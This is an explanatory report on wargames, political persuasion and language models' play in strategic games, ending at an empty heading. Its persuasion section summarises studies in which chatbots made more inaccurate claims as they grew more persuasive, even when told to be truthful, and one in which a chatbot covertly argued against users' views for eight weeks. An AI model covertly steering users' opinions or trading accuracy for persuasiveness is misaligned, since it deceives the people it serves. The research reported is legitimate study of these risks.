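In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. According to a secret American review that the National Security Archive (2015) obtained, the exercise may have inadvertently put relations between the two countries "on a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about how great the danger was. If the review is right, the Soviets saw a threat in an exercise that NATO had not meant as a signal.

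### Who controls the rules?

The clearest records come from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops. Blue, the American side, had 350 people, while Red, which represented a country resembling Iraq or Iran, had 90. The commander of Red's forces was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the military ideas the exercise was meant to test.

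Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum. Zenko (2015) writes in *Millennium Challenge* that the last point was surrender, which Van Riper knew his political leaders could not accept. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) says he expected Blue to attack regardless, because it had moved large forces into the Gulf and ignored two attempts to open talks, and because the United States had recently adopted a policy of striking first. He "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

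Threats commonly fail when the opponent doubts that complying will prevent an attack. Suppose Red loses 1 if it concedes and Blue leaves it alone, 10 if it concedes and Blue attacks anyway, and 7 if it strikes first. If Red thinks there is a 50% chance that Blue will attack anyway, it loses 5.5 on average by conceding, so it should concede. If it thinks the chance is 80%, it loses 8.2 on average by conceding, so it should strike. A more frightening ultimatum can therefore provoke a strike by convincing Red that Blue will probably attack anyway. Schelling stressed that a threat must come with an assurance that the opponent can avoid the punishment by complying, and Blue's threat lacks that assurance.

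Blue missed a signal too. On July 26, 2002, Red rehearsed its attack over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft. Blue's intelligence had already noted that similar flights could be training for a simultaneous strike on an important American ship, but Van Riper saw no reaction. Red then fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. In about ten minutes it sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

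The umpires put most of the fleet back. Van Riper reports that they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships, and based that number on how many ships Blue needed to continue. They then restricted Red more and more. They barred Red from starting a land battle at night, though Blue could, and from firing on certain transport aircraft or using chemical weapons. They also made Red expose its air defences. When Blue lacked the forces to take four disputed islands, the umpires had Red's troops surrender two of them. Van Riper stepped down as commander once his chief of staff began receiving orders from the exercise director.

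General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, defended it in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the real ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic. If he is right, the loss of 19 ships is poor evidence of how a real fleet would have done.

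He also had only 36 hours in which to use the transport aircraft for a real landing, and could not send thousands of soldiers home just because Red had sunk a simulated fleet. These are fair reasons to restart a game. Players can learn a lot by trying again after a defeat, and the Blue commander said he had learned a great lesson from his. But the restart made it impossible to claim that Blue's methods had beaten an enemy who was free to fight back.

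Kernan denied that he had fixed the outcome. The official report, which was not public for another ten years, makes his denial hard to accept. Zenko quotes its admission that the umpires constrained Red until "the end state was scripted" and Blue was sure to win. The summary of the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nonetheless calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. But Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

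Van Riper's full criticisms took longer to emerge. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (Jones, 2024) describes an 11-year effort to get his report declassified. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) presents it as an early warning about the war in Iraq. That somewhat overstates the connection, because Iraq's insurgents did not sink the U.S. fleet.

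The restrictions on diplomacy mattered as much as the refloated ships. Van Riper accepted that the organisers could not let negotiations succeed, because the troops needed a battle. So the exercise could not show whether a threat might get Blue what it wanted without a war. The command that wanted to prove its ideas also had a power over Red that Blue would lack in a real war, because it controlled the umpires who decided which moves Red could make and what those moves achieved.

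### What a wargame can and can't show

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue that wargames are useful for studying how people make decisions, especially in crises too rare or too secret to provide much other data. Players can find options that planners missed, such as Red's attack from commercial ships. Researchers can also identify misreadings by asking both teams what they meant and what they thought the other side meant, which historians can seldom do for a real crisis.

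Researchers learn more if they run the same game many times and change one thing. In Lin-Greenberg's games, groups that had a drone shot down escalated less than groups that lost a crewed aircraft. Schneider and two colleagues ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players, varying what each team knew about cyber weapons. Teams that learned their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable did not rush to strike first. The greater danger came from teams that had a cyber weapon and were overconfident that it would work.

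These comparisons suggest what makes escalation more or less likely, but not how likely a real war is. Proud Prophet seems to have ended in nuclear catastrophe, but a single run could have ended that way even if only one such game in twenty did. Pauly's study of American Cold War wargames found that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. War Room cites games from 2004 and 2018 that ended much like Proud Prophet, but people tend to remember and write about the most frightening games.

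Running a wargame more times would give a more precise estimate of how players behave in the game, but not of how leaders behave in a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, they have hours or days instead of months, and the organisers have usually written a scenario that leads to a crisis. Green's role-players predicted strikes and takeovers well, but he could check their decisions against what happened. Nobody can do that for a nuclear war between great powers, whether people or AI models play the two sides.

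## Why do well-reasoned political messages fail to persuade, and can AI pick better ones?

Well-reasoned political messages often fail because voters distrust the source, hear an opponent's answer or aren't paying attention. AI models can change the minds of paid survey participants, and they predict the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters do. There is much less evidence that they can pick messages that win votes in a real campaign.

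### What the textbook expects of voters

In the simplest model of a campaign, voters learn something relevant, revise their beliefs and choose whatever now looks best for them. In this model, a campaign with the facts on its side only has to present them.

A second model, which Anthony Downs popularised in 1957, explains what parties should offer. It places voters on a line from left to right and assumes that each votes for the nearest party. Suppose five voters are at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, one party is at 50 and the other is at 70. The first party wins the three voters at 10, 30 and 50. The second party does best by also moving to 50, the position of the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on each side.

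But the voter at 90 also notices the second party moving to the centre, and may not vote or may support a new party further right. A single line is also a simplification. When voters care about two separate issues, such as prosperity and immigration, usually no position beats every other, so a losing side can gain by changing the subject.

A third model concerns trust. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, unlike a vow that carries audience costs. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a message can still carry information, but it carries less as the sender's and listener's interests diverge.

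Suppose the true cost of leaving a trade bloc is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the government knows it. Voters want to act on the true figure, but the government wants them to act as if it were 10 higher. Voters can't trust an exact figure, because the government would add 10 to it. The government can still inform voters with a vaguer message, calling the cost "small" if it is below 30 and "large" if it is above. Voters who hear "small" estimate 15, the middle of that range, and voters who hear "large" estimate 65. If the true cost is 30, the government wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates. Below 30 it prefers 15 and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, voters should ignore what it says.

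This model has one speaker and one listener, who knows how biased the speaker is. In a campaign, voters disagree about who is biased, and several audiences hear the same words. A government that predicts disaster if voters choose to leave is also telling foreign governments how badly it will need a deal afterwards, a problem familiar from two-level games. Opponents can also rebut a message, ignore it or talk about something else.

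### £4,300 against £350 million

In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, each side had a famous number. The Treasury estimated that leaving with a negotiated trade agreement would make the economy 6.2% smaller after 15 years than if Britain had stayed. It divided the loss by the number of households and got £4,300 a year for each. The official Leave campaign painted a bus with the claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, and suggested spending the money on the National Health Service.

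Most voters would misread both numbers. The £4,300 was a loss of national output per household, not a cut in family income, and it was relative to a richer future rather than the present. The £350 million left out Britain's rebate, which reduced the payment to about £250 million, some of which the EU spent in Britain. The UK Statistics Authority called the Leave figure misleading.

The Treasury had published a long economic analysis to support its £4,300 claim, so by textbook reasoning more people should have believed it than the £350 million claim. In a June 2016 Ipsos MORI poll, only 17% believed the £4,300 claim and 70% thought it was false. For the £350 million claim, 47% believed it and 39% did not.

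Cheap talk explains part of this. The chancellor, George Osborne, was a leading Remain campaigner, and voters could assume he would warn against leaving whatever the Treasury's economists found. But the Leave campaign had just as much reason to exaggerate, so bias can't explain why people believed one claim more than the other. It may have mattered that the Treasury was forecasting the economy of 2030, while Leave was describing a payment Britain supposedly already made. The poll did not test this explanation.

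The two sides also answered each other differently. Leave campaigners dismissed the Treasury's warnings as "Project Fear" and spent little time on the economics. Remain campaigners argued that the true payment was lower, but £250 million a week still sounds like a lot, and the argument kept people talking about how much Britain paid. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Leave campaign, later wrote that it had used the larger figure partly to provoke this argument. He thought Leave would have lost without the claim, though he had a reason to credit his own slogan.

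Nobody can show that he was right. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so the result would have been different if about 2% of voters had switched, and many things could have moved that many people. The whole country heard both claims, so there is no comparison group, and people who already wanted to leave were more likely to believe the £350 million figure. The Treasury's number may even have helped Remain, because voters who rejected the £4,300 figure could still conclude that leaving would cost something.

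The campaigns also couldn't use the median-voter strategy in the referendum, because the ballot offered only Remain and Leave. The prime minister, David Cameron, had tried to create a middle option beforehand by renegotiating Britain's membership.

### Can professionals tell what works?

Campaigns pay consultants for their sense of what will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether that sense is accurate in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues in a survey experiment with about 23,000 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and about 21,000 members of the public to predict which messages had worked.

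Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated how much messages persuade in general, but once the researchers allowed for this, practitioners were no better at telling strong messages from weak ones. Experienced practitioners and specialists in the issue did no better, much like the game theorists in Green's forecasting tests. Joshua Kalla concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, that practitioners have "fairly poor intuitions". They have little chance to improve, because they can't tell from an election result which of a campaign's hundred messages helped.

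A campaign can test its messages instead. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. It included every experiment from one testing company, Swayable, so campaigns could not hide the failures. The advertisements' effects differed by small but meaningful amounts. Tone, messenger and use of evidence did not reliably predict which advertisements would work best, and what worked in one election often didn't in the next.

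A hypothetical example shows how much testing might add. Suppose the average advertisement moves support by 1 point, and true effects have a standard deviation of half a point. A campaign that measured five advertisements perfectly and ran the best one would gain about 1.6 points on average. If the test's random error were as large as the real differences between advertisements, the campaign would gain about 1.4 points.

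If the campaign shows the winning advertisement to 10 million voters, the extra 0.4 points is worth about 40,000 votes. If it can afford to reach only 50,000 voters, it gains about 200 votes and may not recover the cost of the test. This is why the researchers concluded that experiments "can compound money's influence in elections" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, 2024).

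### Can AI predict the tests?

If a language model could predict the results of these experiments, small campaigns could get most of the benefit almost free. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans answering survey questions after reading a message, then compared the average answers across messages. Across 70 experiments with 476 measured effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The model's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

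Nature published a later version of the study with slightly different totals. The correlation stayed high for experiments that became public only after GPT-4's training, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. If it predicts effects of 6 and 4 points for two messages whose real effects are 3 and 2, a campaign will pick the better message but expect twice the benefit.

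GPT-4 could have achieved its high correlation across 70 different experiments by recognising which kinds of message work, without being able to choose among similar messages. A campaign often has to choose among five versions of one argument whose effects differ by half a point. The Nature version also covers 15 megastudies, which compare many ways of changing the same outcome, so they are closer to a campaign's problem. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts is a low standard if individual practitioners are close to guessing, although pooling their forecasts cancels some of their errors.

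Campaigns also need to know who will like a message and who will hate it. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a message wins over younger voters but drives away older ones. A campaign that used GPT-4 to predict how supporters and opponents would react to the same speech would be relying on it for the kind of effect it reproduced less often.

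*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether models could predict the results of 276 experiments on people's actual behaviour. The models were right about 78% of the time. These were mostly economic experiments rather than tests of political messages, and the score would be less impressive if most of the results were easy to guess.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found that further training on the results of past experiments made models' predictions more accurate. This may again favour large campaigns, because they have the most past results to train on. Much of this research used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and current models may well predict better.

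Republican strategists preparing for the midterm elections have already used AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

### AI in conversation

AI can also persuade people directly. In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes.

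Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and talking with GPT-4o moved it by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the participant added less than half a point. So detailed arguments do persuade people who have agreed to hear them.

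Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fairly directly whether AI can pick better messages. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained model picked one. This added 2.3 points to open models' persuasive effect of 7.3 points. For leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to 9.8, perhaps because the possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter. A campaign that asks one model for a dozen drafts and another to choose the best may have the same problem.

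Greater persuasiveness often came with less accuracy. Fact-checking showed that 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

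But false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. They could still hurt a campaign because an opponent can expose them, although the £350 million claim survived many rebuttals.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. The effect was probably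 smaller in the United States because voters already knew the candidates so well.

The Spokesman-Review reports that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, as judged by an AI fact-checking tool. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the models did this despite instructions to be truthful. A campaign can't assume that telling its chatbot to be truthful will keep its claims accurate.

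Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, offering the humans prizes of up to £1,000 for changing minds in text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

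| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It did not clearly improve their results.

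The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more rather than from choosing better arguments. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

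Other research is less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI and human messages and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. This is compatible with the debating results, since an AI loses its advantage when it can't write more than a person. Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that are harder to reconcile, in which tailored messages and conversations with AI did no better than a single basic argument. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is more convincing on conversation because it was far larger, but both found little benefit from tailoring.

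Changing opinions may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the approaches that most changed opinions were not the ones that most increased signing. A campaign that chooses its message by how much it changes opinions could therefore choose the wrong one for getting people to donate or vote.

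### From a paid survey to a campaign

In these experiments, participants agreed to talk, heard one side and gave their opinion straight afterwards, but a campaign has to find people willing to talk. If it texts a million voters, and the 2% who have a proper conversation with its chatbot move by 10 points on the opinion scale, the average movement across everyone it texted is 0.2 points. Many people can move by 10 points without changing their vote, so this doesn't mean that 0.2% of voters would switch sides.

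The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their 2026 study, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Even without AI, messages that work in surveys can fail in real campaigns. Survey experiments had found that information about how elections work greatly increased trust in them. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an attempt to do the same among about 148,000 sceptical conservative voters around Houston. Roughly half received online videos, texts, television advertisements and postcards in the weeks before an election, but their trust did not increase.

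The best field evidence on AI from the 2026 midterm season concerns a policy rather than a candidate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when it could do so naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

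Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, quiet persuasion shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The estimate for quiet persuasion is too uncertain to rule out zero.

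Much of the problem was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This happened even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and had added features to encourage such talk. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received an argument because of the experiment. A passing remark in a conversation about something else probably persuades much less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

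Users noticed the bias a little and became slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. A company could make the bias stronger, but Velez and colleagues expect that more people would then notice it.

The experiment is a better guide to secret manipulation by an AI company than to a campaign's own chatbot, which can argue openly. Several campaigns tried such chatbots in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, used one to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business predict a revolution, while others think texts are a limited and annoying tool that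 AI won't improve.

Neither report gives evidence that the chatbots won votes, and a candidate's result couldn't show that without a comparison group. Past experience suggests any effect would be modest. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in 2018 by about a quarter of a percentage point, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Turnout is also a different goal from persuasion, since people can act on a reminder to vote without changing their minds.

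AI persuasion may still be worth paying for. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same research found that traditional methods currently reach more people.

Opponents' replies could change which message a campaign should choose. Suppose message X raises support by 6 points when voters hear it alone, but by only 1 point once the other side has replied. Message Y raises support by 4 points alone and by 3 after a reply. X will score higher in a survey that tests each message alone, and an AI model that accurately predicts the survey will also rank X first. But if the opponent is going to reply, the campaign should choose Y.

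## Do AI models misjudge human opponents in simple games?

AI models often misjudge human opponents in simple games, but not always in the same direction. Some expect people to reason more deeply than they do. Others reason less deeply than people, or change their answers when a researcher changes the settings. By late 2025, many models guessed sensibly against people in the beauty contest game. In a less familiar game, people beat models on average, although a few models did better than the average person.

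### Guessing what people will guess

Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 play the beauty contest, in which the player closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins. They copied 16 settings from published experiments, described the human opponents to each model, and collected 50 answers per model in each setting. The table shows average guesses in four settings. The winning number is the set fraction of the human average.

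| Human opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning number | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 1/2 | 27 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 42 |
| Nagel's students | 2/3 | 37 | 24 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 36 |
| First-year students | 2/3 | 29 | 20 | 14 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 42 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 2/3 | 19 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 38 |

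All the models except Llama guessed lower than people did. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing. The table only partly supports this, because a good player should guess lower than the average person. When the fraction was one half, the four models came much closer to the winning number than the average student did. Against the first-year students, three of the models guessed slightly too high. Their clearest mistake was to overestimate the game theorists, who averaged 19.

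The average guess can be near the winning number even when many individual guesses lose. Gemini's guesses in the first row had a standard deviation of 19, so a typical guess was far from 14.

The prompt was also ambiguous about whether to imitate opponents or beat them, because it described each model as having the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. When the fraction is two-thirds, a model imitating one of Nagel's students should guess about 37, but a model trying to beat them should guess about 24. Claude seems to have sometimes imitated its opponents. In one setting it introduced itself as someone with a low score on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist tempting wrong answers, and said it didn't want to overthink its choice.

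The two-player game is a cleaner test because a guess of 0 cannot lose to any opponent. The four lower-guessing models still adjusted to the opponent, averaging between 21 and 26 against a student and between 10 and 15 against a conference participant.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, describes the published version of the study, which replaced three of these models with newer ones. When the fraction was one half, Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 12.7, close to the winning number. Llama 4 Maverick's averaged 2, which was far too low, whereas the earlier Llama had guessed far too high. None of the newer models' explanations correctly identified 0 as the dominant move with two players.

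Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them only whether their opponents were humans or AI models. Seven of the 28, mostly older or smaller, did not adjust sensibly. GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0, whether they faced humans or AI models. The other 21 had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models.

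A guess of 20 would have nearly won against most of the student groups in the table, so these models were fairly well calibrated. Kim interprets the lower guesses against AI as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from their training text that computers calculate better than people.

### One hundred campaign trips

Colonel Blotto is a game about dividing limited resources. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and if they make the same number, they split it. Whoever wins more states wins the duel. Each player submits one plan and uses it in a single duel against every other player.

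There are about 350 billion ways to use all 100 trips, and none of them beats all the others. The table shows the plan that won the third tournament and two plans it would beat.

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament winner | 2 | 22 | 3 | 14 | 22 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal split | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Five states only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

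Against the equal split, the winner takes B, D, E, F and G. It makes only 10 trips to the four states it loses, while the equal split wastes 55 trips on the five it loses. Against the plan that visits only five states, the winner takes B, E, F, H and I. Without its few trips to H and I, it would tie in those two states and lose 5 to 4.

The first tournament had only human players. The second added one plan from each of several language models, and the third matched 207 human plans with 207 from 26 models. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per duel, and the models won 4.37.

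Even a gap that small can decide many duels, because a candidate needs only five states. Going by the published scores, people averaged about 238 of a possible 413 points (58%) in the third tournament, and models averaged about 175 (42%).

Model plans also looked more alike than human plans. In the third tournament, 85% of the models' numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61% of people's. Of the models' numbers, 43% ended in 1, probably because 11 is the obvious number when dividing 100 by nine. More than half of the model plans sent more than 11 trips to at most one state, compared with about 9% of the human plans. Many of these model plans were presumably near-equal splits, which an opponent can beat by giving up a state or two.

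Dagaev and colleagues used the number of states with more than 11 trips as a rough measure of how far a player had reasoned. Splitting trips almost equally counts as level 0. A player who expects this can give up one state and send 12 trips to each of the others, which is level 1. Each further level gives up another state, so a level 4 player has five strong states and four weak ones.

Deeper reasoning did not steadily improve human players' results. Levels 1 to 3 scored no better than level 0 once the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. Level 4 players did clearly better in all three tournaments, but players above level 4 did not reliably improve on that. In the third tournament, level 1 players won the most states, about 5.6 per duel, but level 4 players won more duels, and an 8–1 victory earns no more than a 5–4 one.

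The average also combines very different scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 averaged 291 and GPT-5 averaged 277, well above the human average of about 238. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178, and Llama 3.1 8B only 67. On average, people beat a mixed group that included some very small models, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. The human players were not typical either, since they volunteered through YouTube and the researchers' social networks, and more than half worked or studied in mathematics, science or computing.

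These results don't fit the idea that models lose because they play too much like a textbook. Colonel Blotto is a two-player zero-sum game, so, as in poker, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy can expect at least half the points. That strategy draws a plan at random from a particular mix, which is hard to calculate because there are so many possible plans. Still, the average model did worse than the equilibrium strategy would have.

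The human advantage seems to have come from better rules of thumb, such as concentrating on about five states without abandoning the rest, rather than from reading opponents well. People hardly changed their plans for the third tournament, even though half of the plans in it came from models, which played differently.

### Too rational, or not rational enough?

A 2026 review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, finds that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. But there are many exceptions. For example, in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that models in the beauty contest reasoned at levels 0 to 1, less deeply than people in earlier experiments.

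The type of model explains some of the disagreement. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Across three games, including the beauty contest, the standard models generally reasoned less deeply than people, while the reasoning models often reasoned more deeply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception among the standard models because it reasoned more deeply than people in the beauty contest.

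A model can also match the human average without reproducing a human group's mix of naive and sophisticated players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in the beauty contest. Each size kept returning to one or two numbers, and the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, mostly scattered guesses around the same number. A strategist who uses one model to simulate a hundred voters may therefore get nearly identical answers.

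Larger models don't consistently behave more like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used the 11–20 game, in which players receive the amount they ask for and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. In one family of models, larger versions came much closer to human choices. No comparable pattern appeared in the study's other games, and larger models could be closer to people on one measure but further away on another.

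Temperature can also determine whether an opponent can exploit a model. In matching pennies, one player wins if both pick the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player is easy to beat. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested newer open models on 216 versions of the game. Qwen3.8 always gave the same answer in 122 of them at a low temperature, but in only 2 at the highest temperature the researchers kept.

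Models differ most in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models had fairly similar scores for strategic depth. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best move is to betray the other, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game only once.

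Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated for nine rounds and then always betrayed its partner in the tenth, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

These figures show that models play differently from people, not necessarily that they misjudge people. Claude may cooperate because it expects its opponent to cooperate, or it may cooperate regardless of what it expects. A researcher has to ask the model what it thinks a human opponent will do, then compare its answer with what people did, to distinguish these explanations.

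### Why do models get people wrong?

Textbooks, lecture notes and puzzle sites are full of solved games, so a model may recall a standard answer instead of working out the game it has been given. This would explain why models treated the two-player beauty contest like the better-known version with many players. Teo reaches a similar conclusion about Qwen, whose level of reasoning seemed to depend on the general type of game rather than its details, but did not examine what happens inside the model.

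But the training text also contains Nagel's experiments. In one explanation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the beauty contest, cited studies of how far people reason, and used them to choose 14. The sensible guesses that Kim found may partly reflect recall of such research. If so, they are weak evidence of how a model would do against people in a game nobody has studied. The models did worse in Colonel Blotto, which is consistent with recall, although that game is also much more complicated.

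Another possible cause is that most of these models got no feedback on how their opponents had played. When Kader and Lee had models play ten rounds of the beauty contest and told them the average after each round, the models' reasoning deepened, and reasoning models learned faster than standard ones. However, each model played against copies of itself, so although the experiment shows that models could adapt to those opponents, it doesn't show that they could learn how people play.

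Even with feedback, models may fail to exploit a predictable opponent. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move whenever it lost, so an opponent who had just won with paper could keep playing paper and win every round. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against this program, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost about 20 more rounds than it won.

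People may not have understood the program any better than the models did. People tend to repeat a winning move anyway, which happens to be ideal against this program. The models did better than people against a second program, which repeated its own move after winning.

The order in which a prompt asks for reasoning and numbers may also matter. Kim asked models to write out their reasoning before giving a number, while Dagaev and colleagues asked for the nine numbers first and the explanation last. A standard model in their tournament therefore had to choose its numbers before writing any reasoning, but a reasoning model could work on the problem beforehand. The best models in the tournament were reasoning models, which fits this explanation, but a version of Qwen that averaged only 111 points was also a reasoning model. A fair test would run the same models with both orders, which the tournament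 did not do.

### How people play against AI

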